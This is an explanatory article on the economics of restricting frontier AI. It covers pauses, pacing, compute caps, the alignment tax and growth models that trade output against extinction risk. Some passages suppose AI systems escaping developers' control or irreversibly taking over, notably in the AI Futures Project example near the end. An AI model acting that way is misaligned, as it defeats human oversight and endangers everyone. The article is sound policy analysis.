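# The economic cost of restricting AI, and whether safe AI could come at no extra cost

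## What restriction costs, and what a costless safe technique would change

Restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI) are rules or agreements that limit how developers build AI systems or how people use them. They range from a full halt to training new systems to a safety test that a product must pass before it goes on sale. Researchers and some developers have called for restrictions mainly because they fear that people will use powerful AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, and that developers will lose control of their systems. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time.

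Restricting AI delays or prevents some of its contributions to medicine, science and ordinary business. Some people hope to avoid this loss by finding a way to make AI safe at no cost to developers. Developers would adopt such a technique without being required to, which would remove much of the case for a rule. Direct evidence is thin on both the cost of restriction and the effect of a costless technique, partly because few strong restrictions exist. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), the United States relies on a voluntary arrangement in which developers let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* noted that neither the American nor the Chinese government had agreed to slow AI through regulation by November 2026.

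### Kinds of restriction

A pause halts, for a set period, the training of models stronger than those that already exist. The best-known proposal is an open letter of March 2023, whose signatories asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. A more recent plan would last about ten years and work through hardware. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who helped write it, told Nautilus that manufacturers would stop making chips capable of training frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. Inference means running a trained model for its users, so existing models would stay in service, but the world would give up further improvement.

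Pacing means slowing the rate at which new models become more capable, without halting it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI developer, called for it in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up with the models. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his plan. It begins with independent evaluators who have continuing access to each company, followed by common limits among companies in democracies, and then agreements with authoritarian states where feasible.

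Limits on computing power restrict an input to AI, and can either pause or pace development depending on how tight they are. When tests are required instead, the speed of development depends on the developer's success in passing them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on the subject in his own name, describes one such regime. Before each potentially dangerous step, a company would submit a detailed argument that the step is safe, and it could not lawfully proceed until a neutral third party approved. The cost depends almost entirely on how hard the test is. It is small if current models can pass in a week, but if nobody yet knows how to pass, the requirement amounts to a pause of unknown length. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) includes halting a category of work until it is clearly safe among the ways of slowing AI, and she accepts that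 this could permanently end some kinds of system.

Limits on release require developers to hold back a finished model but don't restrict training. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes these delays from pacing because capabilities keep growing inside the company. Customers wait for a model that the developer may already be using.

### Four kinds of cost

The most general drawback of restricting AI is that its benefits arrive later. Carlsmith, who favours restraint in principle, stresses that this holds even if every country takes part and nobody makes mistakes. In his extreme example, safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would abolish ordinary death. About 60 million people, or 0.75 percent of the world's population, die each year, so each year of delay would mean that many deaths. He also guesses at a 0.1 percent annual risk of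 catastrophes unrelated to AI, which such a system might also prevent. On these figures, a further year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

A restriction may also prevent some benefits permanently, by closing off a line of research or steering developers towards narrower systems that can do less. Grace lists valuable technologies that societies have held back out of caution, including nuclear energy and human genetic modification. Her starkest example is an American ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection. By her account, the ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Because a permanent loss recurs every year, a mild restriction that is never repealed can eventually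 cost more than a severe one that ends. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI would yield $1 trillion a year from 2030. Delaying the start to 2031 would cost $1 trillion once. Permanently ruling out uses worth a tenth of the total would cost $100 billion a year, which would equal the cost of the delay after ten years and exceed it from then on (leaving aside any discount for later years).

Restriction also causes losses for people who invested without expecting it. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column, notes that enormous investment in computing for training already puts developers under pressure to show revenue soon. A rule that postponed the next model would hurt them while they were still bound by those commitments. Part of such a loss is a transfer of wealth, as when a share price falls, and part is real waste, as when specialised chips sit idle while they age. Both parts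 are smaller if investors anticipate the restriction and build less.

Finally, a restricted company may lose customers to rivals, and a restricted country may lose military and economic power relative to its rivals. Carlsmith counts the possibility that democracies would cede an advantage to authoritarian states as one of the serious objections to restraint. It is unclear how much a country would lose, however. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to following American ones closely, so holding back a model in the United States also leaves them with less to learn from.

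These costs differ for a firm, a country and the world. If one American developer delays a model and loses $10 billion in revenue, its customers might spend $7 billion of that with other American developers and $2 billion with foreign ones, and keep the remaining $1 billion. American developers together would then lose $3 billion, and developers worldwide would lose $1 billion. Customers who settled for a second-best model would also lose something that revenue figures don't measure. Even an accurate estimate of what a rule would cost one company may therefore be a poor guide to what it would cost everyone.

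The economic handicap of a restricted developer or country is the output, revenue or competitive position it loses relative to an unrestricted one. Its size depends on who else is under the same rule. A company that holds back alone bears the full handicap, unless it is far enough ahead of its competitors to give up some of its lead. A national rule removes the handicap between domestic companies but not between countries. A worldwide agreement would also remove the handicap between countries if the parties could check on one another, but it would delay the benefits of AI for everyone, because no unrestricted developer would be left to supply them.

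### The safety tax

Besides the costs of restricting AI described above, making an AI system safe has a cost of its own, which researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. The tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe system compared with the best unsafe one. According to the entry on the term at LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion takes place, the word "tax" can mislead because the cost is often developers' time, computing power or weaker performance.

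In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike divides the alignment tax, the added burden of making a model safe, into three kinds. A development tax is the expense of the safety work, such as researchers' time and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a raw model and one fit to release. A performance tax is a loss of ability, which Leike proposes to measure by the extra computing power the safer model needs to match the unsafe one. If the safer model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match the unsafe model, running it takes twice as much computing power, and the tax is 100 percent.

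The idea of an alignment tax seems to come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* that an aligned system takes longer to build because it needs extra code and testing, and because its builders cannot always take the fastest route. The term came into use through Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky in his 2019 talk "Current work in AI alignment". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* lists that talk as the first recorded use and quotes Christiano's definition, the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* gives the same origin for the term.

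Christiano distinguished two responses to the safety tax. One is to get people to pay it, which, according to the EA Forum's entry, can mean persuading individual developers or helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. Restriction belongs with the first response, because a rule that binds all developers makes all of them pay. A costless safe technique would be the extreme case of the second, with a safety tax that is zero or negative.

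LessWrong's entry describes a range of possible taxes. If there is no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum tax, aligning the system makes it useless, which leaves a choice between unsafe AI and no benefit from AI at all, so requiring AI to be safe amounts to banning it. According to the entry, the truth is probably between these extremes, and most people in the field agree. Measurements on current language models have found both positive and negative taxes.

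### Two sellers

Even a modest tax matters if, for example, two companies sell the same AI service and only one makes it safe. The unsafe version costs $100 to supply, including ordinary profit, and the safe version costs $110, a tax of 10 percent. Buyers cannot see the difference, so they choose by price. The unsafe seller can take every customer by charging anything below $110. The safe seller can then sell at a loss, leave the market or drop its safeguards. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or prefers a dangerous product.

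The standard objection to expensive safety measures, as *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* puts it, is that a rival that does not pay the tax undercuts the developer that does. Leike thinks the same 10 percent tax might be prohibitive over time, since customers can easily switch between AI services. As an example, he cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more cautious safeguards than two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and was less widely adopted, though the products also differed in several other ways. He adds that a seller without competitors would also have reason to avoid the tax, because a weaker product is worth less to customers and each day of delay loses sales.

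If the tax falls to zero, both versions cost $100 and the safe seller can stay in business. That is a large change, but the unsafe seller still has no reason to switch, and the market may contain both indefinitely. A slight incentive, such as liability for accidents or a staff preference for the safe version, would be enough to make the unsafe seller switch. If the safe version became cheaper, say $98, competition alone would force the unsafe seller to switch or lose its customers.

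Suppose instead that the safe version still costs $110, but buyers would pay 12 percent more for reliability. A buyer who can recognise the safe version will choose it at $110 over the other at $100 and come out $2 ahead, so in commercial terms the tax is now negative. But buyers need a way to tell the two apart, such as a trustworthy test or a track record. Without one, the unsafe seller can also claim to be reliable, and buyers who have learned to doubt such claims will stop paying extra.

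Even with better information, customers pay for the safety that benefits them, while the risks that lead people to propose restrictions fall largely on others. Suppose that $7 of the extra $10 buys reliability that customers notice, and $3 buys protection for people who never use the service, for instance against a rare accident. A third company that pays only for the reliability can supply everything the customers want at $107 and undercut the fully safe seller.

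If a rule requires the full safeguards, every seller under it has costs of $110, and none can undercut the others by leaving the safeguards out. Buyers pay more, and those who value the service at between $100 and $110 go without it. A foreign seller outside the rule can still charge $105.

### When a costless technique would be enough

A costless safe technique would make restriction unnecessary if it worked on models stronger than today's, if people other than its developer could confirm that it worked, if everyone who builds such models used it, and if it also dealt with deliberate misuse.

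A technique that works on present models may fail on stronger ones. Leike expects that at some point developers will be unable to align more capable models with the same techniques, particularly once the models do work that humans struggle to evaluate. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt treats the tax as varying with capability, and defines it as the ratio of total safety investment to total capability investment needed to keep a technology safe at a given level of power. For some problems, such as making building materials fire-resistant, the ratio falls to almost nothing once someone finds a solution, while for others, such as computer security, the work never ends because each advance opens new routes of attack. He thinks keeping AI safe should be relatively easy if the ratio never exceeds 0.1 percent, but will take very serious coordination if it ever reaches 1,000 to 1. He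 suspects that the ratio will peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. A measured tax of zero today therefore doesn't show whether the tax will stay low or rise later. If a technique worked only on present models, it would weaken the case for restricting their use but not the case for restricting the training of stronger ones.

Confirmation by outsiders matters even though a costless technique gives nobody a motive to cheat. A developer may sincerely believe that its method works and be wrong, and the error may not show in ordinary use. Commercial and political pressure can make this worse. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that a company acting to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff may not choose the measures that reduce risk most. Confirmation is harder still between rival states because, as Carlsmith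 notes, judging whether a system is safe may require access to its developer's most valuable secrets, which no government will readily show to an adversary.

Developers will not necessarily all use a safe technique just because it costs nothing, as the example of the two sellers at $100 showed. They may not know of it, may distrust it or may not want the trouble of changing their methods, and its inventor may keep it secret. Some do not believe in the danger at all, as Carlsmith observes of racing in general. Whether a few holdouts matter depends on the harm, since one uncontrolled system could be enough to cause the worst outcomes. But this gap is the easiest to close by law, because a rule requiring a costless technique costs little more than its enforcement.

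Deliberate misuse is a different problem from loss of control, because a model that faithfully does what its user wants will also do what a criminal wants. Christiano's scheme allows for this difference. In a comment on Christiano (2019), *AI alignment landscape*, the researcher Rohin Shah noted that the tax appears only under alignment, while coping with the wider effects of AI is a separate branch of work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise ties misuse to developers' safeguards, and loss of control to how carefully they train a model and inspect its inner workings. Safeguards against misuse are also harder to provide at no extra cost, because they withhold something that some customers would pay for and tend to block legitimate requests along with dangerous ones. A seller who leaves them out therefore has more to offer.

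## Growth models: how much output is worth giving up to lower the risk

Carlsmith estimated how much a year's delay must lower the risk from AI to be worthwhile. Economists do this kind of calculation more formally, with models. They convert lost output and lost lives into a common unit, usually a year of one person's consumption, and then find the policy that makes people best off on average. Most of the inputs are assumptions, so the models are most useful for showing which assumptions most affect the answer.

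### Growth against extinction

Stanford economist Charles Jones built one of the simplest models of this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024). He supposes that AI raises growth in consumption per person to 10 percent a year, compared with the average of about 2 percent in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of using AI also carries a small chance of killing everyone. Society decides only how many years to use it. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that, if people survive, their consumption stays at the new level forever.

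Call the growth rate g and the yearly chance of extinction δ (delta). After T years of use, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). One more year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for an average American, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption is around $40,000. As people get richer, v rises, since they have more to lose by dying while each extra dollar does less for them. Society should therefore stop when v reaches g/δ.

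If the yearly risk is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, and society should run AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, another dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

When γ is 1, consumption must grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is about one in three. When γ is 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57 percent, so society runs AI for 4.5 years and accepts a total risk of 4 percent. When γ is 3, society stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 percent.

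The yearly risk matters just as much. With a 1 percent risk and γ at 1, it is best to use AI for 40 years. If the risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, below today's v of 6, so it is best not to use AI at all, for any of the three values of γ. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and nobody has evidence that could show which is more accurate.

The formula also implies that people will disagree about restriction even if they agree about the danger. Someone with little to spend gains a lot from growth and has a low v, so Jones expects people in poor countries to accept gambles that people in rich countries would refuse. A worldwide pause set to suit Americans could be too strict to serve the interests of people in much poorer countries.

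### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones then treats the extinction risk as a single gamble, taken when society adopts AI, and allows for the possibility that AI also lowers the ordinary death rate. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, the death rate may fall by half, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction that is worth accepting in each case.

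| How fast the value of extra consumption falls | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption hardly raises the acceptable risk, because there is a limit to how well off consumption can make anyone. Longer lives raise it a great deal. Jones explains that deaths from disease and deaths from AI are in the same units, so a reduction in one can offset an increase in the other. Extra consumption does less to offset the risk because each further dollar adds less to well-being.

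Giving more weight to future generations makes this effect larger. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk, because extinction destroys more. With unlimited consumption and γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI halves the death rate, however, it rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because every later generation also lives longer. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, so a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction to achieve it. Many people would reject that conclusion. Jones notes that in the model, a 10 percent chance of human extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and that many people think extinction is worse.

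These figures compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, so they are a better guide to a permanent ban than to a pause. After a pause, people can still have the longer lives, only later. Jones mentions that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk, but he leaves that option out of the model. Tom Houlden added it in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, and in an August 2025 correction he reports that pausing is best in some cases.

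The harm from waiting then includes the deaths that earlier AI would have prevented, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. Jones's numbers give a rough estimate of this harm. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a year's delay means that an extra 0.5 percent of the population die that year. Counting only people now alive, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.5 percentage points, which is in the middle of Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1. The threshold is lower for anyone who also counts future generations, since extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a year's delay would do them little harm.

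### Pricing a smaller risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that people will build AI and asks how much they should spend to make it less dangerous. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The agencies use figures of about that size.

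At the same rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. American output per person is about $86,000 a year, according to Dave Gilson's (2026) article on the work for Stanford's business school, so removing the risk would be worth more than everything the country produces in a year. If the danger falls within the next two decades, Jones estimates that this could justify spending about 5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) every year. For comparison, he notes that the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly because people cut back their activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount to give up.

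The same rate implies how much a restriction must lower risk to justify its cost. A rule that costs 1 percent of one year's output, or $860 per American, is worth having if it lowers each person's chance of being killed by AI by at least about 1 in 11,600. If it costs 10 percent, it has to lower that chance by about 1 in 1,160. Both reductions are small compared with the risks many researchers fear, although forecasts of how much GDP a pause would cost differ widely.

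The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, but spending may remove only part of it. Jones's full model is mainly about this limit. In his main case, the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 1 percent, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75 percent, half of the largest possible reduction. Each further dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before.

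Even on these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The best amount falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, to 7.2 percent if spending a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk, and to 5.9 percent if no amount of spending can remove more than a fifth of the risk. These figures leave out future generations. Including one future generation of the same size as today's population raises the best amount in the main case to 29.5 percent.

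Because none of the inputs is known, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The share of the risk that spending could remove ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and spending a full year's GDP removed between 0 and 99 percent of that share. The best amount to spend was at least 1 percent of GDP a year in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. Averaged over all runs, the best amount was 8.1 percent of GDP a year.

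The best amount of safety spending was between zero and 1 percent of GDP in fewer than 2 percent of the runs. This is because human life has such a high value relative to consumption that when the first dollar is worth spending, many more usually are too. In the main case, the first dollar buys about $3 worth of safety, by Jones's own approximation. If spending is five times less effective, it buys only 60 cents' worth, and the best amount is zero. The best amount is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

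The 65.1 percent is the share of combinations within ranges that Jones chose, not the probability that large spending is justified. Those ranges give equal weight to very effective and very ineffective spending. Someone who thinks that safety work mostly fails would draw more values near zero and get more runs in which the best amount to spend is nothing. Gilson puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. In slides for an August 2025 talk, Jones was more modest, calling it straightforward to justify a third of 1 percent, or about $100 billion.

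The slides also mention slowing down and investing in safety research as one possible way to reduce the risk, which would make a slowdown a form of safety spending. The model doesn't quite cover that case, because it assumes that income grows on the same schedule whatever society spends on safety. A slowdown would also postpone some of the growth, and its full cost would have to include that loss.

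### Waiting to learn, or learning by using

In both of Jones's models, society knows the size of the risk from the start. Another reason to go slowly is that people may find out over time whether AI is dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning serious social harm such as mass unemployment, AI-aided cyberattacks or disinformation that damages democracy. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't go back to the old one.

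Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so society can let more sectors adopt the technology. In their worked example, the technology initially has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By their formula, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. They also assume that in a disaster, half the adopting sectors would be unable to stop using the technology, and that the harm in each sector would be one to five times its output. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, the best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption, starting slowly with the least dangerous sectors and speeding up later.

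If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent, full adoption should take longer still, almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the potential damage rises faster when the technology grows faster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a few years' delay matters less. But when the harm in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt more quickly.

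In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the harm. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but a regulator would need to know a lot about each sector to set it. A simpler rule temporarily bans the technology where the harm could be greatest and lets companies use it freely where little can go wrong. The model is about how widely people use AI, so it supports limits on use and release more directly than a pause in training. If the danger arises on a developer's own computers before release, keeping AI out of hospitals or schools won't prevent it.

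The argument for waiting relies on Acemoglu and Lensman's explicit assumption that society learns at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. They defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widely used. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) disputes this assumption. He argues that if people learn about harms mainly by using AI in the real world, a slow rollout delays that learning, and it is generally better to adopt AI faster so that people find problems and respond to them sooner.

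His case is stronger if people can withdraw AI once they discover a problem. A company can switch off a faulty customer-service system, but withdrawal is less plausible for a technology on which many people have come to depend. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even if it became clear that they harm learning. Nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone, so for that risk the argument for using AI holds only if smaller accidents give warning of larger ones.

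### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in one model. A company scales up a technology in steps it cannot reverse. Both scaling up and waiting can reveal whether the technology is dangerous. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares too much about the gains or too little about the harm to others.

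They propose a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator raises or holds the cap depending on what it has learned so far. Below the cap, the company chooses its own speed and pays no tax. As an invented example, a regulator might let a developer double the computing power behind its largest model this year, then allow a larger increase next year if tests go well and none if they go badly. In the current debate's terms, this is a form of pacing, with a pause whenever the evidence warrants one.

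The regulator sets the cap at the path it would choose if it controlled the technology directly, using only its own information. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows and however strongly it leans towards risk. Roughly, such a company would go faster than the public would like, so if it chooses to stay below the cap, it has probably learned something that makes caution worthwhile for everyone. The regulator benefits from that private knowledge without having to extract it.

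They also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would always have reason to keep once the company has acted. This is a practical advantage, because a company that expects a rule to change has little reason to plan around it.

The same result holds if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer. But Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. Their work also does not support restriction at every stage. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

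### Whether moving faster could be safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, by contrast, argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that slow progress can itself be dangerous. As Jones summarises their view, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face a high risk of destroying itself but not yet rich enough to spend what it should on safety. Growing faster may then be best, because it would end the dangerous period sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman describe an earlier version of the model, in which the risk rises with consumption at first and falls once society has moved enough of its research into protection.

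The argument concerns the total risk over the period before people develop good protection. That risk depends on how long the period lasts and on the hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hazard is 0.1 percent a month during this period. If the period lasts 20 years, the total risk is about 21 percent. If faster progress shortens it to 10 years, the total risk is about 11 percent.

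This works only if going faster doesn't raise the monthly hazard too much. If doubling the speed of progress doubles the hazard to 0.2 percent a month, the total risk over 10 years is again about 21 percent. If the hazard more than doubles, the total risk rises. That could easily happen with AI if safety research takes a certain amount of time however fast the systems improve. The original argument is also about general economic growth, which pays for safety research and makes people value their lives more. Faster research on making AI systems more capable might not do either.

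In Jones's spending model, more time to prepare helps when the danger arrives at a fixed point. With 5 years, the best policy is to spend 16.9 percent of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.78 percent. With 20 years, the best policy is to spend only 10.2 percent a year, and the remaining risk falls to 0.62 percent. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner and Trammell is therefore largely about whether the danger comes from being in a risky period or from reaching a particular level of AI before anyone knows how to handle it. Most proposals to restrict frontier models assume the second.

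### The inputs nobody has measured

All these models take the size of the risk as given. The usual source is a survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Jones cites it but uses 1 percent in his main case to be cautious. The researchers' estimates concern an event that has never happened, and they could be far too high or far too low.

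How much a given amount of money or delay would improve safety is even less certain. Nobody has observed a year of safety research lowering the chance of extinction, and there is no obvious way to observe it. Jones's figure for the effect of a year's GDP is an assumption, as his yearly risks were. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI, at least treats the productivity of safety work as uncertain. Such models can at most provide a threshold, such as the risk reduction of 1 in 11,600 that would justify giving up 1 percent of a year's output. Whether a particular pause would meet the threshold depends on facts about AI and the people building it that can't be derived from economic theory.

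How much output is worth giving up depends partly on whether other developers slow down too. Jones's models have a single decision-maker who chooses for everyone, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's has one company and one regulator, so these models leave out the disadvantage a developer faces if it slows down alone. Jones described the developers' situation to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to keep racing even though all of them would be better off if they slowed down together.

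## Models of a slowed frontier and of competing developers

Jones's models treat safety as something society buys with money. For developers, safety largely requires computing power that they could otherwise use to serve customers or train stronger models. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this tradeoff in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and two companion papers, all preprints from November 2026 that have not been peer reviewed. Their main inputs are judgments from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

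### Four ways to slow American developers

The group calls its proposals tentative and says it spent about a week on them. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Companies might still generate data for later training, and their staff would keep making existing models cheaper to run.

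A looser rule would reserve at least 70 percent of each company's computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. But much research serves both safety and capability, and a company knows better than its regulator which it is pursuing. The group would therefore require companies to publish their safety research, so a company that passed off capability research as safety research would be paying for results its competitors could use. However, companies might also keep their best methods out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models. The group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent for safety research and raising it once the arrangement works.

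Companies could instead keep training new models but use only older ones to help with AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most if AI were greatly speeding up AI research, which is when the group thinks the danger is greatest. If AI contributed little to the research, the rule would barely slow progress.

The group prefers a cap on the risk itself, such as 1 percent existential risk per company per month, if governments can run it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk. A company could then move fast whenever it had good evidence that doing so was safe, and it would have a reason to choose a safer method even if that method were less efficient. Fixed shares of computing power do not reward safer methods. They also provide most of the extra time early on, when models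 are weaker, whereas the group thinks time is most valuable later. But a risk cap depends on judgment. Companies will press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it dislikes.

A cap of 1 percent a month is also lenient. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42 percent. By comparison, the group notes, American aviation rules allow a 1-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group proposes such a high cap because it thinks a country acting alone cannot wait long. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models.

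The group illustrates the cap with an example that starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. A well-run cap lowers that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will progress and how hard it will be to make safe, and it offers the numbers only "for the sake of example". Gan's results depend heavily on these numbers.

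### Whether a regulator can limit both danger and delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. The total doubles every six months, and stronger models speed up the research that produces their successors. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which protects against every later model:

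hazard = (danger from the current model + danger from the step to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

The hazard halves each time S rises by about 0.69. Slower development means more months of exposure to each model but also gives safety researchers more time before the next one.

The regulator wants to promise that the monthly hazard will never exceed a cap, which Gan sets at 4.9 percent for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. It also wants to promise that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a longer delay could let a rival country take the lead. The regulator has to choose a rule before it knows how productive safety research is.

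It cannot keep both promises unless safety research halves the strongest model's hazard about 5.8 times. Without any safety knowledge, that hazard would be 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the cap. A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. At 2.82 a month, a catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average.

With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. Safety research then has 20 times its usual computing power, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so learning is only 2.7 times as fast. The halvings take 17.2 months in total. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the permitted delay is 12 months, so the regulator has 30. It can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes. Below that, it has to accept more danger or more delay, whatever rule it chooses.

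Even 0.57 may not be enough, because a developer that spends everything on safety never builds the stronger model. Gan therefore proposes a plan intended to work in practice, called "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the research that would have taken 50 percent of the total takes only 12.5 percent. The other 87.5 percent can go to more safety research.

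This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan could not determine whether any plan works. At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed with the assumed productivity. Customers lose all the services they would have received in the first two years, but only 13 percent of the value over five years, because services grow so fast that most of their value comes later.

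If the regulator can be sure that safety research is as productive as assumed, a milder version is enough. The developer spends 7.5 months on safety alone, then gives 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of five-year services and about half of two-year services, and the risk is again 8 percent. Evidence about how well safety research works is therefore valuable in this model, since it reduces the loss of five-year services from 13 percent to 4.1 percent while keeping the same two promises.

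Gan measures services with an index based on computing power and model quality, and leaves out prices and revenue, so these figures are not forecasts of lost GDP. A real company would need other funding for the 30 months in which the stricter plan gives its customers nothing. On the other hand, the comparison assumes full-speed development provides five years of uninterrupted services, although on the same assumptions it has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

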